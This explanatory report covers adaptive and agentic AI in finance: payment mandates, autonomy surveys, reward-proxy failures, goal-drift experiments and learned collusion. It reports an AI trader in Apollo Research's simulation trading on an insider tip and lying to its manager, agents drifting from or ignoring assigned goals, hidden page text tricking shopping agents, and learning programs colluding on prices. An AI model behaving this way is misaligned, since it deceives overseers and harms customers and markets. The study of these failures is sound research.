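The agent's policy may also change while the mandate stays the same. Suppose an agent keeps notes on past orders and treats every item the customer doesn't return as a success. The customer may keep an expensive bag of dog food because returning it is a nuisance. The agent then learns to buy expensive dog food, just as a fraud model learns to accept the frauds that nobody reports. By June it may be buying things the customer didn't expect in March, all within the £100 limit.

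The payment company also needs to know which agent it is dealing with. The UK has no register of agent operators, and Mills says a firm currently cannot tell a customer's agent from an impersonator. Payment and technology companies are building their own systems for this, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol from Stripe and OpenAI. Breeden worries that competing protocols will create "walled gardens". A customer might then have to set and cancel permissions separately on each platform.

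### When the agent buys the wrong thing

A signed mandate settles some disputes easily. If the agent spends £120 against a £100 limit, the payment company should have blocked the order. If the shop sends the wrong item, the customer has the same complaint as any other shopper. The mandate is less help if the agent spends £38 on adult dog food for a customer who has a puppy, because the signature is valid, the price is within the limit, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

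UK law generally makes the payment provider liable for transactions that the customer didn't authorise. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that someone who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any single purchase, so it is unclear which ones count as unauthorised. It suggests that regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with the customer's permission for the agent to act within set limits. That would help more with a £120 order, which exceeds the limit, than with an order within the limit for dog food the customer didn't want.

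The law on human agents offers a partial guide. Pinsent Masons also reports a speech by Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, who said that a principal is typically responsible for an agent who stays within the remit they were given. On that reasoning, the customer would pay for the dog food. This seems harsh if the agent's developer could have prevented the mistake and the customer couldn't. It is harsher still if a dishonest shop hid text on its page to trick the agent into ordering. But making the developer pay for every disappointing purchase would go too far, since some will result from vague instructions.

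The US has a similar gap. CBA, a trade body for US banks, says that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from many unauthorised transactions, but that it isn't clear how the law applies to agents.

Uncertainty about who is liable could also stop agents from acting alone. Mills argues that a firm unsure of its liability will sensibly require the customer to confirm each step. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. If both are right, fully delegated shopping will stay limited until the rules change.

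Mills and Breeden differ more on how much needs to change. Mills judges the FCA's overall framework sound, though he says the payments rules aren't ready for agents. Breeden said the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and may need more sophisticated rules on accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a possible shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

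The UK Treasury has started to consider new rules for payments by agents. Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) explains that a consultation from 14 July to 6 October 2026 asked how authentication, consent and liability should work for these payments. The government has already decided to remove the detailed requirements for extra authentication from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. According to Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026), the Treasury hopes to respond by the end of 2026 and have the new regime in force by the end of 2028, though that date could slip. Until then, a customer's chance of getting a refund may depend on which platform the agent used, because each platform or card scheme sets its own terms.

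## How much of finance runs on systems that change themselves?

Nobody has measured how much of finance runs on systems that change their own strategies. Surveys usually cover whether firms use AI and how much they let it do on its own, not whether it learns. Two surveys come closer, with figures of 2% and 36%.

The lower figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA. "Automation with dynamic models" made up 2% of the AI uses described by the 118 firms that replied. A dynamic model is presumably one that keeps updating after its release, which would make it adaptive. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, with 32% of uses. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Firms normally fit such a model to past data and freeze it until the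 next retraining.

The higher figure covers banks only. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 36% of banks continuously retrain or update their AI models, based on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, a research company, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. That description fits a payment router that learns from every result, but it could also fit a credit model that a bank refits each month, with staff approving each version.

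The two figures may be consistent, because one counts uses of AI and the other counts banks. If 2% of all uses involved a dynamic model, spread randomly across firms, a firm with nine uses, the median in 2024, would have a 17% chance of having at least one dynamic model. A large UK bank with 39 uses, the median for that group, would have a 55% chance.

Neither figure is weighted by the money each system handles. A dynamic model that routes all of a bank's card payments counts the same as one that sorts its staff's email. In the 2024 survey, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low importance to the business and only 16% as high importance.

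Only 19% of the 300 banks monitored their models in real time for falling accuracy, so at least 17% continuously update models without this monitoring. SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

### What the 2026 survey counted

The Bank and the FCA ran their survey again in the summer of 2026. It was open to all firms until 31 July (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and that 105 of them completed the full version, which included questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

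| Type of agent | What it may do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Advise a person, who decides | 80% | 84 |
| Acting within rules | Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act alone, but get a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

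The shares add up to 150% because a firm can have several types of agent. The last row probably represents only two of the 105 firms, so even with random sampling the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. The sample wasn't random, because firms chose whether to reply, and those with more AI may have been more willing to reply.

Firms mostly used agents for office work and writing code. Only 16% had agents that communicate with customers automatically. At most 9% were using agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year.

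The 2024 survey also has a 2% figure for autonomy, but this doesn't show that autonomy stayed the same. In 2024, 2% of all uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, while in 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. A fraud model that blocks cards by itself could count toward the 2024 figure, but it would count toward the 2026 figure only if the firm called it an agent.

Other comparisons between the two years are also uncertain. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) says generative AI now accounts for 56% of reported AI systems, whereas foundation models accounted for 17% of AI uses in 2024. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, such as LLMs,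 so the two categories overlap but are not identical. The increase is large enough that it is probably real, but perhaps few of these systems are adaptive. An LLM that summarises documents usually keeps the same weights and instructions until somebody replaces them.

Survey wording can greatly change estimates of autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. The gap shrinks if "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, which 46% of the UK firms allowed. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a separate global survey in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond pilots.

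### Does machine learning really drive 60–70% of share trading?

These surveys seem to conflict with a much larger figure for share trading. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of equity volumes in the United States and other major markets. Although the article appeared in a research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), the figure is not presented as an official estimate. A note in the article says that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the ECB's.

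Anand and colleagues take the 60–70% figure from a book-length report, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025), but give no page, date or method for it. The figure could therefore cover programs that keep learning, programs that use a trained model at some stage, or every kind of algorithmic trading.

The estimate more likely describes algorithmic trading in general. Estimates of about this size for automated trading were already common around 2010, long before the recent spread of machine learning. The share of trading that uses machine learning would also be hard to measure. An exchange may know that a program placed an order, but the order looks the same whether the program learned its policy or a person wrote it.

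If the figure does cover all algorithmic trading, the share done by adaptive systems can't be higher and could be far lower. Suppose programs do 65% of trading, half of that uses a trained model, and a tenth of that half comes from systems that keep learning. Adaptive systems would then account for about 3% of all trading. The half and the tenth are invented, and nobody has published good estimates to replace them.

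Two accurate studies of the same market could also report very different shares of trading by programs, depending on how they count trades. If programs place 65% of both buy and sell orders by volume, and orders are matched at random, programs are on at least one side of about 88% of volume, but on both sides of only 42%.

Large firms describe their own use as limited. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report from 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. This probably refers to choosing what to buy and sell. Large banks have long used algorithms to split up orders after someone has made that choice, and some of those algorithms may learn.

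### What firms leave out of their answers

Firms classify their own systems, and "agent" has no fixed meaning. A market-making program that posts thousands of quotes a day without approval fits the UK survey's description of broad autonomy, but its owner may have run it for ten years without ever thinking of it as an AI agent. Another firm may use the word for a chatbot that follows a short script. The survey could therefore miss some very autonomous systems and include some that barely act.

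Firms may also not know whether a system learns. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms in the 2026 survey considered most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank that rents a fraud-scoring service sees a score for each payment, but it may not know when the model was last retrained unless its contract requires the supplier to announce changes. Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the terms that firms now focus on more when they negotiate AI contracts.

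The managers who fill in the forms may not know about some systems. In the survey of 300 banks, 92% said at least one of their LLMs had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. If staff let such a model keep notes from one task to the next, its behaviour could change without anyone recording it as an adaptive system.

Many firms weren't in the UK survey. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions that the FCA supervises around 9,000 small firms that report trades in wholesale markets. Even if all 196 respondents had come from that group, they would have been about 2% of it, so a small trading firm with one very adaptive strategy could easily be missing.

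### Bots that individuals run

Surveys of regulated firms leave out people who run trading bots on cryptocurrency exchanges and prediction markets. These bots could be more adaptive than a bank's systems because their owners don't need a risk committee's approval to let them learn. But most of the evidence about them comes from scattered counts and individual reports.

The hydrologist who built his own trading system cites a report that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots. This is weak evidence about how many individuals run bots, since some of these accounts may belong to professional firms. A bot is also just a program that places bets, and it could be following a fixed rule, such as buying whenever two related prices don't match.

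Some crypto and prediction markets record trades on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Researchers could estimate how much trading in these markets is automated by finding accounts that trade all night or respond within a fraction of a second, then adding up their volume. They would still have trouble counting owners, since one person can run many accounts. Detecting learning is harder still, because an account's trading may change either because its program learned something or because its owner rewrote the program.

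Barton and colleagues had more direct evidence, since they could see the instructions and memories of agents that one company ran for its users. But a study of one company can't show how many people trust such agents with their savings.

Far more people ask AI for help with investing than let it trade for them. The Paypers reports the FCA's figure that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, though that help could be as basic as explaining what a bond is. In the Mills Review's survey, only a fifth of UK adults were willing to use AI that acts alone.

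Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These restrictions may keep bots away from ordinary bank accounts for now, but they do little to limit bots on crypto exchanges, many of which let customers connect their own programs.

### Why officials call current use limited

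The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, considered AI agents in November 2026. Business Quarter reports that the committee believes firms still make only limited use of agents in systemically important functions, meaning activities whose failure could disrupt the wider system. The committee wants safeguards to be strengthened as firms give agents more authority, partly because it fears that agents could speed up withdrawals and market swings.

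Business Quarter doesn't explain why the committee judged current use to be limited. The October survey is consistent with that judgement, since few firms expected agents to execute trades or start payments. But the judgement covers only agents, and a bank with no agents in its payment system could still rely on a fraud model there that retrains every night.

At three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, banks and insurers explained why they hold back on AI (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Participants said that risk departments approach AI cautiously, which may delay its release. Several said that firms have traditionally approved a model by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, and that this approach won't be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution is necessary. Some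 of it came from a shortage of skilled staff, which firms can fix by hiring and training.

That caution may not last. In the survey of 300 banks, 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031, and 63% of the leaders would accept a model they couldn't explain if it performed better. Agents have also become more sophisticated since July, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which describes incidents that showed how hard they are to control, both individually and in groups.

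A count of firms could be slow to reveal a shift toward autonomous agents. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI had 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly important. If three of those ten gave agents broad autonomy over payments or lending, the survey's figure would rise only from 2% to about 5%, though those agents might handle a large share of the country's transactions.

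## How does an adaptive system drift from what its designers meant?

Drift from intent is behaviour that departs from what a system's designers wanted, whether or not the measured reward rises. Surveys of how many firms let their systems act alone don't measure drift, because a system can have a lot of freedom and still behave as its designers intended. Drift doesn't require a bug. The reward may leave out something the firm cares about, or the market may have changed since the system learned. The system may also stop collecting evidence after a loss, or reach its goal by means that nobody effectively ruled out.

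### A reward that leaves out bankruptcy

A reward is a proxy, a measurable number that stands in for what the designers want. A trading firm wants to make money and stay in business. Average daily profit is easy to compute, but it measures only the first goal.

Suppose a learning program chooses between two strategies each day. With one, it quotes prices in a busy market and earns $1,000. With the other, it sells options that insure the buyer against a sudden fall in share prices. On most days it keeps a $2,000 premium, but about one day in 500 prices crash and it loses $400,000.

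| | Quoting prices | Selling crash insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on an ordinary day | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss on a crash day | None | $400,000 |
| True average per day | $1,000 | $1,196 |
| Average in a 250-day year with no crash | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Average in a year with one crash | $1,000 | $392 |

A program given the exact odds would still choose to sell the insurance, because it earns $196 a day more on average. But one crash can bankrupt a firm with $300,000 of capital, and the chance of at least one crash is 39% within a year and 78% within three. The average counts a crash as the loss of 200 days' premiums, but the firm may not survive to earn them back.

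The problem is worse for real programs because they have to estimate the odds. About 61% of years have no crash, and in data from one of those years, selling insurance earns twice as much as the alternative and never loses. If the payout were $600,000, selling insurance would be worse even on average, earning $796 a day. The data from a crash-free year would be exactly the same, so a program trained on it would still choose to sell insurance.

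Even a crash may correct the program only for a while. With a learning rate of 0.1, the $400,000 loss cuts its estimate for selling insurance from $2,000 to −$38,200, and the program goes back to quoting prices. If it chooses at random between the two on 10% of days, it still sells insurance on about one day in 20. After 36 of these sales without a crash, spread over roughly three years, the estimate is back above $1,000 and the program returns to selling insurance.

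Charging the strategy for the loss it would suffer in a crash works better than using the Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by its variability. The insurance profits hardly vary in a year without a crash, so the Sharpe ratio would rank the insurance even higher. A daily charge of 0.3% of $400,000 takes off $1,200, which leaves $800 even in a calm year. But someone has to think of the crash and estimate its size before it happens.

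One small case shows how an agent can be given a plausible target and still lose money. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who gave an LLM agent about $30 to use on the prediction market Kalshi. He told it to research sports games and bet on the most likely outcome, and he said it was terrible at that. His instruction was to win bets, which is different from making money. If a contract costs 65 cents and pays $1, an agent that wins 60% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per contract. The agent won about 60% of its trades on Bitcoin prices and eventually lost everything. The article doesn't give the prices it paid, so oversized bets could also explain the loss.

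The memory experiments by Wu and colleagues give stronger evidence that a proxy can fail to measure what it is meant to. Their agents scored past notes, but the scores mostly tracked the market rather than what the notes contributed.

### When the market stops matching the policy

A system can also have the right reward but a policy that no longer earns it. Suppose the pension fund's selling program has learned that when the price dips by 10 cents in a minute, it recovers eight times out of ten, so the program waits after a dip. Waiting gains 10 cents a share when the price recovers and loses another 10 cents when it doesn't, for an average gain of 6 cents a share.

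Then a large investor starts selling its holding over several weeks, and only three dips in ten recover. Waiting now loses an average of 4 cents a share. The program's network still gives an 80% chance of recovery because its inputs look the same as before. That figure reflects what happened after similar dips in the training data and doesn't show whether the market still works that way. A network also gives an answer for inputs unlike any it trained on. If it learned from days when volatility was between 10% and 30%, it will still produce a precise-looking number when volatility is 80%.

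If the fund has frozen the policy, the losses continue until someone notices. An adaptive program corrects itself, but it loses money while it learns. Its estimate falls below the break-even point of 50% after about nine dips with a learning rate of 0.1, or about 46 dips with a rate of 0.02. If each delay affects 10,000 shares, the expected cost is $3,600 at the higher rate and $18,400 at the lower one. When the large investor finishes selling, the program will be wrong again until it relearns the old pattern.

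Rahman and Tabassum's loan comparison suggests that failing to adapt is harmful, but so is reacting to a change that soon fades, as the lender Upstart's model did in the third quarter of 2025. Upstart's index of economic conditions rose by almost 0.2 points, and borrowers started to repay faster. Its finance chief, Sanjay Datta, said faster repayment is generally a good sign for credit in the longer term. In the short term, though, it reduces the interest a loan earns, so new loans need higher rates to compensate. Fee revenue was about 6%, or roughly $17 million, below the company's plan. American Banker reported that the platform originated about $2.9 billion of loans, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion.

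Upstart said it saw no material deterioration in consumer credit. If that is right, the model gave too much weight to a temporary change, which is the opposite of a frozen policy's mistake. But part of what looked like a learned reaction may have been a management decision. Gainey McKenna & Egleston (2026), a law firm seeking investors for a class action against Upstart, summarises a complaint about Model 22, the version launched in May 2025. The complaint alleges that Upstart's executives acknowledged they had "knowingly" calibrated the model to be more conservative earlier in the quarter. The firm has an interest in publicising this allegation.

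### Why one loss can end the learning

The selling program can relearn because it sees what happens to the price whether it waits or not. Many systems see only the results of the option they choose. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered this limited feedback as another explanation for behaviour that people usually put down to a dislike of risk. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

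Suppose a system decides each month whether to stay invested in a fund. Staying pays 1.5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, which is 1.2 on average. Leaving pays a certain 1. The system's estimate for staying is exactly right at 1.2, so it stays. Its learning rate is 0.5. After one loss, the update is

$$1.2 + 0.5 \times (0 - 1.2) = 0.6$$

Leaving looks better than staying now. Once the system leaves, it gets no more results from staying, so nothing corrects the 0.6. If it no longer explores, it gives up an average of 0.2 a month forever, a sixth of what it could earn.

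A long run of gains doesn't protect the system. Its estimate can't rise above 1.5, and any loss cuts it in half, to at most 0.75, which is low enough to make the system stop investing. With a 20% chance of a loss each month, only about 11 of 100 such systems would still be invested after ten months, and about one after twenty. A lower learning rate delays the problem. At 0.1, one loss lowers the estimate from 1.2 to 1.08, and a second in a row lowers it to 0.97. Even from the highest possible estimate, four losses in a row are enough to make the system stop investing.

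Exploration helps less than one might expect. If the system chooses at random 10% of the time, it tries staying about once every 20 months while its estimates favor leaving. One gain lifts the estimate from 0.6 to 1.05, and the system goes back to staying. But some of these trials end in losses, so each absence lasts an average of about 31 months. The system then stays for only about five months before the next loss, so it avoids the better option most of the time even though it never stops learning.

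In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell studies learners that choose an option less often after a bad result but don't abandon it. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates an option collects less of the evidence that would correct the mistake. A lender that turns away a group after a bad year has the same problem, because it collects less evidence about whether those borrowers would repay.

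Anand and colleagues found the effect in a simulated mutual fund where each investor decides whether to redeem (sell its shares back to the fund). All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fund's fundamentals were strong and gave them no reason to. Staying carried a small risk of getting nothing, and each default during training reduced the value the algorithm assigned to staying. Investors run by LLMs didn't learn from payoffs in this way, and none of them redeemed when fundamentals were strong. This is good evidence that the mechanism can appear in an ordinary learning algorithm, but it doesn't show how often real funds are affected, since algorithms there could use different learning rates and explore more.

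A firm may have trouble noticing this kind of drift because it causes no losses. The system in the example earns exactly 1 every month, and its records don't include what it would have earned by staying.

### Means that nobody effectively forbade

A trading agent may also succeed by a method its owner would have rejected. An instruction to raise profits covers every way of raising them, and designers can't list all the unacceptable ones. Even when they ban a method, the ban may exist only as text in the agent's prompt.

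In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, placed GPT-4 in a simulated trading firm. The model was under pressure to improve its results and received a tip about a coming merger. It had also been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

Nothing in the simulated firm blocked the order. A real bank can keep a list of shares that its staff and programs may not trade, and have software reject any order for those shares. This works only if someone knows about the tip and adds the share to the list.

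Apollo's experiment shows that an LLM trader could break a rule and hide it, but it doesn't show how often a current model would, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and Apollo designed the situation to tempt it. Newer models have been tested in a simulated investment firm to see whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal it was given. Those tests don't offer the agent inside information, so a model could pass them and still trade on a tip.

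### Do LLM agents keep their assigned goal?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four LLMs act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Each agent had a standing instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In each simulated quarter, it received new share prices and used software tools to buy and sell. The researchers divided the shares into two groups, so that buying for one goal worked against the other.

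The researchers then pressured the agent with emails in which clients and staff complained about the firm's direction, and with news articles about rivals doing better. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal. To measure drift, the researchers compared the share of available money that the agent put into the right group with its share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

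Agents told simply to maximise profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 quarters, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for those told simply to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely removed most of the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human manager told to maximise profit might also respond if clients kept complaining about pollution.

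The agents had more trouble in another test, where they had to maximise profit until the firm's assets reached a set level and then return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't buy the wrong shares in any of 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones. Someone who checked only an agent's latest purchases could therefore conclude that it had switched goals, even though most of its portfolio still served the old one.

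Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by changing the record that the agent read. Replacing the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length caused little drift, so the length of the text was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models were partly copying the pattern of their earlier actions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers called the evidence only suggestive.

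Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models and a more explicit instruction. They measured drift from what the agent held in each quarter:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in the right group} - \text{money in the wrong group}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right group and 30% in the wrong one scores 0.3. Under this version of the score, an agent can return to zero by correcting its portfolio. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models stayed at or near zero, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

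The newer models did worse when they took over from another agent. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record and portfolio of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, then let the new model trade for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version of the test that included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

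Changing an agent's instructions partway through didn't always change what it pursued. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profit for 15 quarters, then edited the standing instruction to ask for lower emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. In most tests the researchers ran each model only ten times, and results often differed between runs.

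These results matter to a firm that replaces a poor agent with a better model, because a new model given the old agent's full record may continue the behaviour that the firm wanted to stop. Similarly, an agent in Barton and colleagues' study kept citing strategy text after it had been deleted. But the size of the effect depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the handover in a simulated hospital emergency room, where agents only had to put patients in order, most models recovered.

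An agent may also start with habits that its owner doesn't want. According to the Los Angeles Times, Nesler's share-trading agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and he repeatedly had to push it toward riskier trades. The newspaper attributes this to the cautious financial advice that LLMs absorb during training. After his changes, the agent made about 7% in 30 days with simulated money, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500. But its portfolio fell by as much as 22% along the way, so the original caution would have suited many investors better.

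### Losses from live systems

Several live systems lost money or missed their targets in 2025 and 2026, but the best-known cases don't clearly show a learned policy drifting. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency gift to a stranger on X and sent all its holdings instead. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* reports that an OpenAI employee had built the agent days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

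Finance.ua's *ШІ-бот випадково переказав незнайомцю $250 тис. у крипті* attributes an AI agent's mistaken payment to a misread API, the interface through which the agent sent the money. The agent sent more than 52 million of another token instead of 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency. The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the quoted price, but the market was so illiquid that the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000. Nothing in this account suggests that the agent had learned to give its money away. It had a lot of autonomy and made one error, and a cap on the size of each payment would have limited the damage.

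Theft is a separate problem from drift. In May 2026, attackers took about $170,000 from 14 wallets at Bankr, an AI trading bot, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026).

Bad instructions can also look like drift. Nesler's sports bets are probably an example, since the agent appears to have done what he asked. Upstart's lost revenue is the closest of these cases to a failure caused by learning, because a model that responds to new data reduced lending more than the company wanted. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of that reduction came from the model's response and how much from the calibration that staff chose.

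To show that learning caused a loss, an investigator would need the policy before and after it changed, the results that changed it, and the reward it was meant to increase. Customers of retail trading platforms may have little chance of getting such an investigation. Finder reviewed the published terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents and found that all five leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood states in its terms that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect.

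Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which would immediately expose an error like Lobstar Wilde's. This check would be much less useful for an agent told to "grow my savings" that had gradually learned to sell crash insurance, because every trade would fit the instruction until the crash came.

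## Do trading algorithms learn to collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

A trading system that learns can move away from what its designers wanted. When two such systems trade in the same market, they can also converge on strategies that raise both their profits at other people's expense.

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price by $1. A trader who buys *x* units while the other buys *y* then earns, in dollars,

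$$x(12 - x - y)$$

| | Orders | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | $18 | $18 |
| First trader cheats | 4.5 and 3 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Competing traders buy 4 units each, because neither can then earn more by changing only its own order. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. If the traders formed a cartel to maximise their joint profit, they would buy 3 each. But a trader who expects the other to buy 3 earns the most by buying 4.5.

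Cheating gains $2.25 once. If both traders then go back to buying 4, the cheater earns $2 less per round than it would have under restraint, so it takes two such rounds to outweigh the gain. Restraint therefore lasts only if cheating brings punishment later and the traders give enough weight to later profits.

For simplicity, the example fixes the price impact at $1 per unit. In a real market, the impact changes as market makers revise their guesses about who is buying, and other people's orders also move the price. Those orders can make it impossible to punish cheating, because traders usually see the price but not each other's orders. Restraint raises the price by $6 and cheating raises it by $7.50, so a trader might treat any rise above $6.75 as cheating. If random orders typically move the price by 30 cents, the trader would catch over 99% of cheats and raise a false alarm less than 1%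 of the time. If they typically move it by $15, the trader would catch 52% of cheats and raise a false alarm 48% of the time.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

Research on the problem expanded with studies of shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for two competing products. Each program saw both prices from the previous round and tried to raise only its own profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the programs typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

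Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to punish cheating, which high profits alone don't prove, by forcing one program to cut its price. The other retaliated, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Tran and Yu (2026) got the same result with their own Q-learning programs in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. One round after the forced cut, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much, and the program that had cut first lost money overall.

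Those sellers could see each other's prices. Traders have to infer what their rivals did from a market price that also reflects everyone else's orders, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to trading.

### The same experiment with traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which each round brings a new asset, such as an option about to expire. Two programs are given the asset's future payoff as input and choose among 15 order sizes. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker uses past data to set a price that balances limiting its inventory against limiting pricing errors.

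Each program uses Q-learning and observes the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. That gives 3,100 possible situations and a table of 46,500 entries. The programs cannot communicate, and neither sees the other's orders or profits. They try random actions at first and gradually stop doing so. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

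When there was little random trading, the programs earned about 75% of the extra profit a cartel would make over competing traders, so their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. In the two-trader example, each trader would earn $17.50 instead of $16.

To find out why, the researchers moved the price with an unexpected random order. When that order was tiny, about 0.25% of a program's usual order, the programs didn't react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, then somewhat less aggressively in the round after. The initial increase was similar for all three sizes. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back while the price stays within the range they expect and compete hard for a while after it leaves that range.

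The researchers then hid the previous price from the programs, and the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs needed that price to keep holding back, and weren't just slow to learn to compete.

Neither program had to reason about the other to learn this behavior. Early on, both trade at random, and large orders do well against a random rival. Both programs therefore start the next phase with large orders. These do badly against each other, so the programs lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Through occasional trials, they learn that a small order earns more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Once both have learned this, small orders lead to moderate price moves, which lead to more small orders. After a big price move, the programs still estimate that large orders will earn the most, so they place them and punish each other without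 planning to.

### Collusion from bad luck

When random trading is heavy, the programs can infer very little from the price about what their rival did, so price triggers stop working. The programs still earned extra profit because they had learned, for a different reason, to avoid large orders.

A random price move changes the profit on an order of 4.5 units by 50% more than on an order of 3 units. Large orders are therefore more exposed to the hot stove effect, in which a bad result stops a program from trying an option again. The programs drop large, aggressive orders too early, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Both programs end up trading cautiously, and each profits from the other's caution.

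| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Why orders stay small | Large price moves lead to aggressive trading | Bad luck has lowered the estimates for large orders |
| What the rival does after a forced cheat | Trades aggressively in the next round | Nothing |
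| Effect of more random trading | Less extra profit | More extra profit |

Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Neither works well when noise is moderate, so extra profit is lowest then.

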